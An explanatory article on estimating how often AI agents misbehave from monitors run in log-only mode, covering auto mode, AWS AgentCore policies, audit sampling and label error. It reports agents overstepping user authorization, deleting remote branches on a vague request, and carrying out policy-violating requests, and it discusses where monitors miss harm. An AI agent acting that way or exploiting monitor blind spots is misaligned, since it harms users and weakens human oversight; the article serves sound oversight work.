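# Estimating how often AI agents misbehave from monitors that log but do not block

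## What a monitor that does not block records

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. Each action is one tool call, such as a shell command, a payment or an email. A session is the whole series of actions, from the user's request to the end of the task. Because some actions can delete data or move money, companies that deploy agents often place a monitor between the agent and its tools. The monitor is a set of rules or a second model. It reads each proposed action with some of the context and returns a verdict, often with a score. A flag is a verdict that the action should not run.

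A monitor in enforcement mode stops a flagged action before it runs. In log-only mode, also called "shadow mode", it records the verdict and lets the action run anyway. Teams tend to start in log-only mode because a faulty rule does no damage there. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a rule against repeated boilerplate that, on its first production run, wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten content sources shared for good reason. The developers fixed the rule the same day. If the rule had been enforced, the false alarm would have recurred daily.

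Teams also want to use such logs to estimate how often the agent does something harmful and how often the monitor, once it can block, would stop something harmless. The log doesn't give either rate directly, and a single session is enough to show why.

### One session under two settings

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log of incidents with Claude Code, its coding agent. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work in a code repository, stored either locally on the user's machine or remotely on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them.

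Auto mode is Anthropic's monitor for cases like this. Before the command runs, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose and the output of its tools so that the agent's excuses and text planted in files can't influence the decision. The classifier would flag this deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

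Up to this point, the monitor's mode makes no difference. In log-only mode, the software then writes the flag to the log and sends the command on. The server deletes the branches, the agent receives a success message, and the session continues as it would have without a monitor. A colleague may notice a missing branch the next morning, or the deletion may go unnoticed.

A monitor that blocks stops the command before it reaches the server. Auto mode returns a denial to the agent in place of the command's output, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to route around the block. The agent might then delete only the local branches, or ask which ones the user meant. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and escalates to a human. A log-only monitor lets the command run, so its record does not show what would have happened after a denial.

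The log row is the same whether or not the flag was correct. From here on, a harmful action is one that should not have run, judged by a stated standard applied with full context. If the user did want the remote branches gone, the deletion was harmless, and enforcement would have wrongly blocked it.

Some monitors that do not block run later than a blocking monitor would. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reported that OpenAI's monitor for these agents reviews each session after it ends, including the models' internal reasoning and tool use. This is a reasonable way to find misbehavior but a poor guide to what blocking would do, because a blocking monitor would have to judge each pending action without seeing the rest of the session.

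### AWS and the two meanings of LOG_ONLY

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers both blocking and log-only modes in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. A gateway intercepts tool calls and checks each one against written policies before allowing or denying it. This feature became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers can turn on log-only mode at two levels, and the setting is called LOG_ONLY at both.

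LOG_ONLY can be set on a single policy or on the policy engine, which holds all the policies for a gateway. If the engine is in LOG_ONLY, no policy blocks requests, even one marked ACTIVE. If the engine is enforcing, one policy can be in LOG_ONLY while the ACTIVE policies still deny requests, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*.

When the whole engine only logs, the record shows what the agent does when no policy blocks it. When a new policy logs beside live ones, the live policies have already stopped some actions and the agent has reacted to that, so the record shows only what the new policy would add. AWS therefore keeps two counts. LogOnlyMatches is the number of requests on which a LOG_ONLY policy fired, and LogOnlyDecisionFlips is the number on which it would have changed the decision. If a new refund rule fires on a refund that an ACTIVE rule already denies, LogOnlyMatches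 rises by one and LogOnlyDecisionFlips stays the same.

AWS computes flips for each LOG_ONLY policy separately, so one request can count as a flip for two overlapping policies. Adding up their flips therefore overstates how much the two would block if both were switched on. AWS treats a sustained count of zero flips as the signal that a policy is safe to promote. Zero flips mean that the policy would not have affected recent traffic, but they do not show whether it would catch anything harmful.

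### What a usable row holds

The monitor's verdict can be hard to find. In *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*, Kanno (2025) set a refund limit of $1,000, put the engine in LOG_ONLY mode and requested refunds of $500 and $2,000. Both went through, and the ordinary application log showed a start followed by a success for each. The DENY on the larger refund appeared only in a separate trace, along with the mode and the reason. Both kinds of record carry a trace identifier, so an analyst can join them if someone turned on tracing beforehand.

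Joined up, a row for the branch deletion might look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Example | Why an analyst needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | The full delete command, with its pattern | A reviewer cannot judge a truncated command |
| Context the monitor received | The user's messages and the earlier tool calls | Allows a rerun of the monitor on the same input |
| Score and threshold | 0.82 against 0.70 | Shows what another threshold would have flagged |
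| Monitor version | Rule set 14 | Keeps verdicts from different monitors apart |
| Verdict, and whether the check finished | Flag; finished | Separates a real "allow" from a check that failed |
| Mode, and any other live monitor | Log-only; none live | Fixes which world the row describes |
| Position in the session | Action 9 of 31 | Locates the first flag and what came before it |
| What then happened | Command ran; 14 remote branches deleted | Gives the reviewer evidence of harm |

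Some monitors receive much more context than others. Under AWS's *policy schema constraints*, an AgentCore policy gets only the tool's input parameters. For the branch deletion, it would get the command but not the request that led to it. Auto mode's classifier also gets the request. A reviewer who later labels the action may need more than either monitor had, such as the list of branches the agent was looking at. The log should therefore keep the fuller session alongside the monitor's input.

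The score matters because thresholds change, and a log of yes-or-no verdicts would give error rates for only one threshold. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) rescored saved verdicts, which were on a scale of numbered levels, without running any model again. When only level 4 counted as a block, one guard let 19.6% of attacks succeed and blocked 3.6% of benign episodes. When level 2 and above counted, it let 3.2% of attacks succeed and blocked 14.6% of benign episodes.

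The policy version matters for a similar reason. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues at Uber (2026) record the policy version with every decision and freeze each policy before testing it. Without that field, an analyst would pool the star-rating rule's misfires with verdicts from the repaired rule, and the combined results would not describe either version of the monitor. The separate entry for whether the check finished follows a proposal in Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, which has separate fields for the action taken and the outcome of the check.

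### Why a count of flags is not a misbehavior rate

In the example below, a monitor logs 100,000 actions and flags 500 of them, and we assume for now that someone knows which actions were harmful. The counts are invented, but they roughly match the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode, which missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of benign ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
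| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 99,480 | 99,500 |
| Total | 120 | 99,880 | 100,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful: 120 in 100,000, or 0.12%.
- Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful: 100 in 500, or 20%.
- Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags: 100 in 120, or 83%. The miss rate is the remaining 17%.
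- The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags: 400 in 99,880, or 0.4%.

The monitor here flags only one harmless action in 250, a false positive rate of 0.4%. But its precision is 20%, so four flags in five are wrong, because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones. People often confuse these two measures.

The log supplies only the right-hand column. To see how little that settles, split the flags by whether the action was harmful. Harmful flagged actions make up base rate × recall of all actions. Harmless flagged actions make up (1 − base rate) × false positive rate. Every flag falls into one group or the other, so:

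**flag rate = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate**

That is one equation with three unknowns. Many combinations give the same 500 flags:

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful actions in 100,000 | 120 | 480 | 2,000 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 100 | 400 | 100 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Recall | 83% | 83% | 5% |
| False positive rate | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.41% |
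| Precision | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The flagged actions in cases A and C have the same make-up, so a team that reviewed all 500 flags would get the same answer in both, though one agent misbehaves almost 17 times as often as the other. The team can tell the cases apart only by reviewing a sample that includes unflagged actions.

Even if the monitor's error rates are known from elsewhere, the estimated base rate is very sensitive to the false positive rate when harm is rare. Rearranging the identity gives base rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate). With a flag rate of 0.5%, recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%, the base rate is 0.12%. If the false positive rate were really 0.3%, the base rate would double to 0.24%, and at 0.5% it would be zero.

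A log with no flags is just as ambiguous. After its repair, the observer in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* ran for 26 days without flagging anything. That is good evidence of few false alarms, but it doesn't show whether the agent did nothing wrong or the monitor missed its misbehavior. Pal and colleagues apply the same caution at Uber. They use block rates, and disagreements between a logging policy and the live one, to choose cases to investigate, and they require independently labelled examples before they quote an error rate.

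### Rates per action and rates per session

A low rate of harm per action can produce a much higher rate per session. If each action is harmful with probability r, independently of the others, a session of n actions contains at least one harmful action with probability 1 − (1 − r)^n. At the base rate of 0.12%, that is about 6% of sessions with 50 actions and about 21% of sessions with 200. The rate is higher in the longer sessions only because the agent takes more actions.

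The same formula applies to false alarms. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a team at the software company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of session transcripts, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but at a false positive rate of 0.4%, 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions and no harmful ones would also show a denial.

Flags within a task are usually not independent, though. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested a monitor that drafts a plan of permitted tools for each task and flags calls outside it. On 76 attack-free tasks, averaging about 3.6 calls each, it flagged 73 calls, or 26.5%. If the flags had been independent, up to about 67% of tasks would have had at least one. Only 40.8% did, so the flags clustered. Clustering is expected with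 this design, because a plan that omits a needed tool can trigger a flag each time the agent calls that tool. Analysts should therefore count flagged sessions directly rather than estimate them from the rate per action.

### The four quantities a decision needs

Whoever decides whether to switch on blocking needs four quantities, each per action or per session.

**Harm without blocking** is the base rate of harm when every action runs. *LEANGUARD* (2026) gives a small example from a benchmark of tool-using agents. Without a guard, at least 33 calls that the written policy forbids ran and changed something, in 28 episodes.

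**Harm that would remain with blocking** includes the harmful actions that the monitor misses and any that the agent turns to after a denial. With the guard on, no call that the *LEANGUARD* policy denies went through. This result shows less than it seems to, because the guard enforces the same policy that defined the forbidden calls, so the count would miss any harm outside that policy.

**Harmless actions blocked** is the quantity closest to the log's own flags, but a block in a benign session can be correct. In *TACT-Bench* (2026), a guard called PG-CHECKLIST blocked at least one call in 24.7% of benign episodes. Some of those calls were unauthorized, and others passed once the agent got a required confirmation. In 8.1% of benign episodes, the guard never approved a call that the task authorized.

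**Tasks lost** is the number of tasks that fail because of blocking. Of the 101 episodes in that 8.1%, 100 failed, but Anthropic says that after a false positive in auto mode, the agent typically has to retry only once. The reply the agent gets may partly explain such differences. In *LEANGUARD*, agents completed 72.7% of tasks with no guard and 70.9% when the guard gave feedback with its denials, a difference that could be due to chance. They completed 68.9% when the guard gave denials without feedback, a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

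## Estimating both rates from a reviewed sample

If people review some of the logged actions and label each one harmful or harmless, a team can estimate two of these quantities from a log-only record: harm without blocking and harmless actions blocked. The quality of the estimates depends mostly on which actions people review.

### What a review of flags leaves out

Most teams would start by reviewing the flagged actions, because there are few of them and nearly all the unflagged actions are routine. In an invented example, a monitor logs 1,000,000 actions and flags 5,000. Reviewers read a random sample of 500 flagged actions and judge 100 of them harmful. Precision is therefore about 20%, which means about 1,000 of the 5,000 flags are correct and 4,000 are false alarms. But even if the team read the other 4,500 flags, it still wouldn't know the recall or the base rate.

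Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias, because doctors tend to verify a diagnosis only in patients who test positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) describes 500 hypothetical patients screened for cancer by imaging. Of the 100 patients with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the biopsied patients, imaging catches 50 of the 55 cancers, so its sensitivity (the medical word for recall) appears to be 91%.

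The 40 biopsied patients with normal images represent 400, though. If cancer is equally common in the rest of that group, imaging missed about 50 cancers, not 5. Similarly, the 75 biopsied patients with abnormal images represent 100, so imaging caught about 67. Sensitivity is then 67 in 117, or 57%. The false positive rate falls from 42% among the biopsied patients to 9%. This correction, which Begg and Greenes published in 1983, assumes that only the test result influenced who had a biopsy.

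*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that precision needs no correction under the same assumption. If doctors also choose patients for other reasons, such as symptoms, the precision estimate is biased too. The same happens with an agent log when a reviewer opens the flags that look alarming or that a user complained about. A team should therefore pick flags at random even if it only wants to estimate precision.

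Researchers often overlook the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found unrecognized verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

A team could instead take the missing rates from a benchmark. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that this doesn't work for precision, because precision depends on how common misuse is, and benchmark builders make misuse far more common than it is in real traffic. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend directly on the base rate, but they depend on the benchmark's mix of harmful and harmless work.

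### Weighting each label by what it stands for

The remedy is to review some unflagged actions as well, at a lower rate, and correct for the difference in rates. An audit sample is a set of logged actions that a team draws with known probabilities and a reviewer labels. Knowing the probabilities matters more than making them equal. An action's label counts for ten actions if its chance of review was 1 in 10, and for 199 if the chance was 1 in 199. This multiplier, one divided by the chance of review, is called the inverse-probability weight.

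Write π for an action's chance of review and y for its label, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The estimate of the number of harmful actions in the whole log is then:

**estimated harmful actions = sum of y / π over the reviewed actions**

This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, published in 1952. It is right on average because a harmful action has probability π of being sampled and counts as 1/π when it is, so its average contribution to the total is exactly one. This holds for any π above zero, but the estimate leaves out harmful actions that have no chance of review.

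In the million-action example, suppose reviewers also read 5,000 of the 995,000 unflagged actions and find 2 that are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions in the log | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Reviewed | 500 | 5,000 |
| Weight of each label | 10 | 199 |
| Harmful in the sample | 100 | 2 |
| Estimated harmful in the log | 1,000 | 398 |
| Estimated harmless in the log | 4,000 | 994,602 |

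The estimated base rate is 1,398 in 1,000,000, or 0.14%. Recall is 1,000 in 1,398, or 72%. Blocking every flagged action would wrongly stop about 4,000 actions, or 0.40% of the harmless ones, even though 80% of the flags are wrong.

Without the weights, the same labels give badly wrong estimates. Reviewers found 102 harmful actions, and the monitor had flagged 100 of them, so recall would appear to be 98%. The base rate would appear to be 102 in 5,500, or 1.9%, which is 13 times the weighted estimate.

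### How far to trust two missed actions

Statisticians call groups that are sampled separately, such as the flagged and unflagged actions here, strata. When reviewers draw at random within each stratum, the variance of the estimated total is a sum with one term per stratum:

**variance = sum over strata of N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / (n − 1)**

Here N is the number of actions in the stratum, n is the number reviewed, and p is the harmful share of those reviewed. The factor (1 − n/N) shrinks to zero as n approaches N, because no unreviewed actions are then left to estimate.

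The formula gives a standard error of about 85 harmful actions for the flagged actions and about 281 for the unflagged ones. The audit therefore estimates the number of false alarms precisely. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 3,830 to 4,170 wrongly blocked actions, or a false positive rate of 0.38% to 0.42%.

The same method fails for missed harm because it gives 398 plus or minus 550, a range that includes negative numbers of missed actions. The method assumes a symmetric normal curve, but a count of two could easily have been much higher and could not have been much lower. An exact interval uses the count itself. If samples like this had an average of 0.24 finds, there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding two or more, and if the average were 7.2, there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding two or fewer. Multiplying these limits by 199 gives about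 48 and 1,440 missed actions. With flagged harm held at 1,000, recall is between 41% and 95%.

After 5,500 reviews, the team has a tight estimate of one rate but a very loose estimate of the other, recall. If reviewers had found one fewer case of misbehavior among the unflagged actions, estimated recall would have been 83%, and one more would have made it 63%. Cronin and Vickers describe a study of a human papillomavirus test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, because none of the verified patients with a negative test had the disease. They calculate that a single missed case would have cut the figure to 70%. A heart-disease study in which doctors had verified 32 missed cases was stable. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and finding 25 or 40 missed cases instead would have moved it by only three percentage points. The stability of the estimate depends on the number of missed cases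 in the sample, and more reviews help only by finding more of them.

A monitor may have missed many harmful actions even if reviewers find none in a sample of unflagged actions. If a share p of the unflagged actions is harmful, the chance that n random reviews find none is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper confidence bound on the harmful share is about 3/n after n reviews with no finds. This is known as the rule of three. For 5,000 reviews, the bound is 0.06%, or about 600 missed actions, and recall could be as low as 63%.

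Webber studied the same problem in legal document searches in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012). Lawyers need to know a search's recall, which is the share of relevant documents it found. Webber points out that a team judged on its point estimate has an incentive to review fewer of the unretrieved documents, because a small sample is likely to contain no relevant ones and make recall look perfect. In simulations of large legal searches, the normal 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. For one team in a 2009 evaluation, the normal method gave an upper limit of 107% for recall.

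Webber recommends a Bayesian interval instead. The analyst starts each stratum with a weak prior, equivalent to half a harmful and half a harmless item, and updates it with the labels, then draws many plausible values for the harm in each stratum, computes recall for each draw and reports the middle 95%. These intervals had the right coverage on average in all three of Webber's simulated settings. For the million-action example, with the flagged harm again held at 1,000, the method gives recall of about 44% to 92%, which is only slightly narrower than the exact interval.

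### How many labels rare harm needs

*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that if reviewers pick actions at random from the whole log, the variance of estimated recall is recall × (1 − recall) / (number of labels × base rate). The base rate is in the denominator because only the harmful actions in the sample carry information about recall. At a base rate of 0.14%, a team would need about 58,000 labels to estimate a recall of 72% with a standard error of five percentage points.

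Reviewing flagged actions at a higher rate does little to improve the recall estimate. If the 5,500 labels in the example were spread evenly over the log, recall would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and reviewing flagged actions at the higher rate reduces it only to about 14. The extra labels on flagged actions mainly improve the estimate of false alarms.

Some teams use a model to label, which lets them review far larger samples. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used model graders at OpenAI to measure 20 kinds of misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations. In GPT-5.4 Thinking's traffic, fabricated facts appeared in about 322 of every 100,000 turns and extremist content in about 4.6. A random sample of 5,000 turns would have only about a one in five chance of including at least one case of extremist content.

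Even with OpenAI's sample of about 700,000 turns, Williams and colleagues could not rule out rare kinds of misbehavior that their categories did not cover. They assumed that their audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in the sample, and they allowed for up to 10 such kinds. Under those assumptions, they could rule out only kinds that occurred in more than 0.00286% of turns, or about 1 in 35,000. For rarer failures, they suggest sampling more heavily where misbehavior is likely and correcting for the resulting bias.

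### Using the monitor's score to choose what to review

A monitor's score is usually somewhat informative even below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, an action that scored 0.65 is more likely to be harmful than one that scored 0.02, so reviewing the higher-scoring action is a better use of a reviewer's time.

Suppose that 20,000 of the 995,000 unflagged actions in the earlier example scored between 0.40 and 0.70, and that this band holds 320 of the 400 missed harmful actions. The other 975,000 actions hold the remaining 80. If reviewers spread 5,000 labels evenly over all the unflagged actions, the standard error of the missed count is about 281. If they put 1,000 labels in the band and 4,000 in the rest, it falls to about 160. An even spread would need about three times as many labels to match that. The reviewers would also expect to find about 16 missed actions, compared with two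 under the even spread.

This split follows Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. For harmful-or-harmless labels, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p), where p is the share of actions in the stratum that are harmful. In the million-action example, the products are 5,000 × 0.4 = 2,000 for flagged actions and 995,000 × 0.02 = 19,900 for unflagged ones, so the team labels about one flagged action for every ten unflagged. This split is best for estimating the total amount of harm. A team that cared only about recall would label even more unflagged actions, and one that cared only about wrongly blocked actions would shift its labels to flagged ones.

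Nobody knows p in advance, and a small pilot can give a badly wrong estimate of it. If a team reviews 500 unflagged actions and finds no harm, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the rule gives that stratum no further labels. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a result by Cai and Rafi that noise from a small pilot can make the rule less efficient than equal allocation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a constant to every stratum's estimated standard deviation so that no stratum's share falls to zero. This method saved 22.9% of the labels on average in tests of model accuracy on exam-style benchmarks.

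Pinterest uses a continuous version, in which each item has its own chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run daily for more than a year and estimates what share of views went to content that broke a policy. Each item's sampling weight is its number of views multiplied by (score^γ + ε). The exponent γ sets how strongly the sample leans toward high scores, and the small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. For agent actions that each count once, the weight is score^γ + ε.

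In three policy areas, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with sampling by views alone. The system can still use the labels to produce an estimate for all views, because it divides each label by the item's known chance of selection. It uses the score only to choose items for review, not as a label.

Making the sampling depend more strongly on the score eventually widens the interval. Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% were violations, and drew 10,000 labels at each of several values of γ. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because nearly all the labels were on high-scoring items and the few low-scoring ones had very large weights. The team measures this effect with the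 effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. At γ = 4, the 10,000 labels were equivalent to only about 100 equally weighted ones.

A poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues severely degraded the score in the same simulation, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. A team monitoring agents can therefore select what to review using a monitor it doesn't trust, as long as it records the selection probabilities.

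Liu and colleagues got less favorable results with weights that differ from item to item. Two such methods failed to beat plain random sampling on their benchmarks, because items that looked easy but turned out to be failures had very large weights and dominated the estimate. These results don't contradict Pinterest's, since the benchmarks involve common errors and Pinterest's violations are rare. Both groups trace the problem to harmful items with low scores. For a first audit, it is probably safer to divide items into a few score bands and sample randomly within each, because every item in a band then has the same weight and the variance formula above applies unchanged.

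### Why every action needs some chance of review

The reviewed sample needs to include some of the lowest-scoring actions. A monitor with good rules for file deletion may give a score near zero to an email that leaks a customer list, because none of its rules concern email. If reviewers never read low-scoring actions, their estimate omits that entire kind of harm, and the interval around it does not account for the omission.

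A related failure occurs when people use a classifier to choose its own training examples. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) cites earlier findings that the classifier may never select a cluster of cases for labelling if the cluster was missing from its first labelled set, because it misclassifies those cases with high confidence. Overall recall can hide this, since it doesn't show which parts of the target class the classifier finds.

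The safeguard is to give every action a minimum chance of review. Marchant and Rubinstein do this by choosing a fixed share of the actions to label at random and the rest by score. A minimum of 1 in 1,000 also caps the weight at 1,000. Actions with no score, perhaps because the monitor's check timed out, need a chance of review too. Pinterest gives unscored content a typical score, such as the day's median, so that it can still be sampled.

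A floor makes the estimate valid, but the low scores can still make it vary widely from sample to sample. Suppose reviewers label 1,000 actions in the band and 4,000 below it, as planned, and find 16 harmful actions, all in the band. The estimate is then 16 × 20 = 320 missed actions, and estimated recall is 76%. One harmful action among the 4,000 would have added 244 to the missed count and lowered estimated recall to 64%.

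*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern in estimates of how often fine-tuned models fail. Where the sampling covered the fewest of the model's actual failures, the weighted estimates were far below a direct count, or far above it when a rare failure was sampled once and dominated the estimate. The low-scoring actions are also uncertain. Reviewers found no harmful actions in 4,000 reviews, but by the rule of three, the 975,000 actions below the band could still contain as many as about 730, and recall could be as low as about 49%. The team has learned a good deal about near misses by using the score better, but very little about harm that the monitor doesn't recognize at all.

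### Actions from the same session

An agent that misreads a request at the start of a session may take ten harmful actions because of it. If the sample includes all ten, the reviewers are seeing repeated effects of a single mistake.

Correlation between labels matters most when reviewers sample whole sessions, which is often sensible because they have to read the surrounding session to judge any action in it. If each session has m actions and the correlation between the labels of two actions in a session is ρ, the variance is about 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent labels. Suppose reviewers label 5,000 actions by reading 200 sessions of 25 actions each, and ρ is 0.2. The factor is 5.8, so the 5,000 labels give about the same precision as 860 independent ones. The analyst should therefore add up the harm within each session and compute the variance from the differences between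 sessions.

Drawing single actions at random avoids the penalty when estimating the logged month, but it doesn't help with a forecast. If the 1,000 harmful flagged actions came from 40 sessions, next month's number depends on whether there are 30 or 50 such sessions, and the interval for this month's log doesn't include that variation. One way to include it is to resample whole sessions from the audit many times, with their labels and weights, and measure how much the estimate varies.

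Estimating a rate per session requires a sample of sessions. If reviewers sample actions at random, a session with 200 actions is much more likely to appear than one with 10, and reviewing one action doesn't show whether the other 199 were harmless. Reviewers can still favor suspicious sessions by making the chance of selection rise with the highest monitor score in each session, with a minimum chance for low-scoring sessions. They then weight each sampled session by one divided by its chance of selection.

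### Judging other thresholds with the same labels

A reviewer's label doesn't depend on the threshold, so one audit sample can serve for every threshold if the log kept the scores. For a threshold t, the estimated harm caught is the sum of y/π over reviewed actions that scored t or more, and recall is that sum divided by the sum over all reviewed actions. The team can count the flags at t directly in the log. Subtracting the estimated harm caught from that count gives an estimate of the number of wrongly blocked actions.

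Continue with the audit that found 16 harmful actions in the band and none below it, and suppose that 1,500 of the 5,000 flags scored at least 0.90. If 150 of the 500 reviewed flags are among them and 70 of those are harmful, the sample gives these estimates:

| Threshold | Flags | Harmful actions caught | Wrongly blocked | Recall if no harm scored below 0.40 | Recall if 730 harmful actions did |
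| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 1,500 | 700 | 800 | 53% | 34% |
| 0.70 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 76% | 49% |
| 0.40 | 25,000 | 1,320 | 23,680 | 100% | 64% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.40 would catch about 320 more harmful actions and block almost 20,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 60 for each additional harmful action caught. This comparison doesn't depend on the unknown number of harmful actions scored below 0.40, so the team can choose between the two thresholds with fair confidence even though its recall estimates are poor.

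Marchant and Rubinstein tested this kind of reuse on matching product records, where about one pair in a thousand was a true match. They estimated precision and recall at 1,024 thresholds from 5,000 labels. With score-guided sampling, the estimated curves stayed close to the true curve and were reliable enough to choose a threshold. With plain random sampling, the curves varied so much that Marchant and Rubinstein call them "essentially useless".

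Saved scores can also reduce the labelling needed to compare versions of a product. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) explains that labelling every arm of every experiment separately would cost too much on a platform running hundreds of experiments at once. Dobi and colleagues describe using one labelled sample to estimate how often items at each score are violations, then applying those rates to the scores in each arm. For agents, the old rates would be wrong if a new version caused harm that the monitor scored differently.

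The labels can also be used to evaluate a new monitor if the team can run it on the saved context. The old weights remain correct because they depend only on how the reviewers chose the actions. But the estimates may be rough if the new monitor flags many actions that the old one scored near zero, because only a few labels cover those actions, each with a weight of 244. In that case, the team should review an extra batch of the newly flagged actions. If an action had a chance π₁ of entering the first sample and an independent chance π₂ of entering the second, its chance of being in at least one is 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂), and its new weight is one divided by that chance.

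## When reviewers err and when the log is incomplete

The estimates so far assume that every reviewer's label is correct and that the log holds every action. Neither assumption is quite true in practice, and because harm is rare, a small error in either can change the estimates a lot.

### What a label claims

A reviewer who labels an action harmful may mean that it broke a rule, that it went beyond what the user authorized, or that it caused damage. One action can meet one of these standards and fail the others:

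| Action | Broke a rule | Exceeded authorization | Caused damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user asks which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some worthless promotions itself | No | Yes | No |
| A user asks the agent to share a whole folder with a new engineer, and one file in it is for HR and managers only | Yes | No | Only if the engineer reads or passes on the file |
| A user asks for a permitted database update, and an unknown bug wipes a table | No | No | Yes |

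In the first case, *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 286 tasks, each with a defined limit on what the user had authorized. The agents overstepped that limit in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, but 36.6% of the oversteps came from tasks in which overstepping did no direct harm to safety or privacy. Counting only oversteps with direct harm would have lowered the rate to about 12%.

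The folder case comes from *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026). Wu and Gong gave five models 60 requests that would break company policy, with no sign of the policy in the requests or files. Each model went ahead with at least 54. A reviewer who reads only the session would call these actions harmless, because the session doesn't show who may read the file. Reviewers who label by rules therefore need the company's permission records as well as the log.

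Damage is the hardest standard to apply consistently. In log-only mode, reviewers can sometimes observe it, as when a colleague reports a missing branch the next day. Other damage is discovered months later or never, so recent actions look safer than old ones unless reviewers wait equally long before labelling each one. Once the monitor starts blocking, a stopped action does no damage, and reviewers can only judge what it would have done. A team that labels by observed damage before blocking starts and by judgment afterwards can't compare the rates from the two periods.

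It is safer to base the main label on rules or authorization, using only what someone could have known before the action ran, and to record damage in a separate field. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) similarly uses a model judge that gives a coding agent one score for how far it exceeded the user's mandate and another for the consequences. Its narrower judges, which each check for one specific behavior, also mark which verdicts were close calls.

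### Correcting for a reviewer's error rates

Even with a clear standard, reviewers make mistakes. Recall and the false positive rate have the same meaning for a reviewer as for a monitor, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate. The earlier identity for the flag rate also applies to reviewers, with the observed rate of harmful labels in place of the flag rate. Solving it for the true rate gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

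**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)**

Suppose reviewers label 0.2% of actions harmful, and their recall is 90% and their specificity 99.9%. The true rate is (0.2% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or about 0.11%. In 100,000 actions, about 111 are harmful and the reviewers recognize 100 of them, but they also mislabel about 100 harmless ones. If specificity were 99.8%, mistakes on harmless actions would account for the whole 0.2%, and the estimated true rate would be zero. At 99.7% the estimate is negative, so either the specificity is wrong or the observed rate is low by chance.

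Recall matters much less here. With specificity at 99.9%, the true rate is 0.125% if recall is 80% and 0.100% if recall is perfect. Dobi and colleagues reach the same conclusion for Pinterest's measurements of rare violations. Errors on harmless items push the measured rate up, so the team rechecks the labels before trusting a sudden rise. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but applies the correction when the labeller's false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias is large enough to be mistaken for a real trend.

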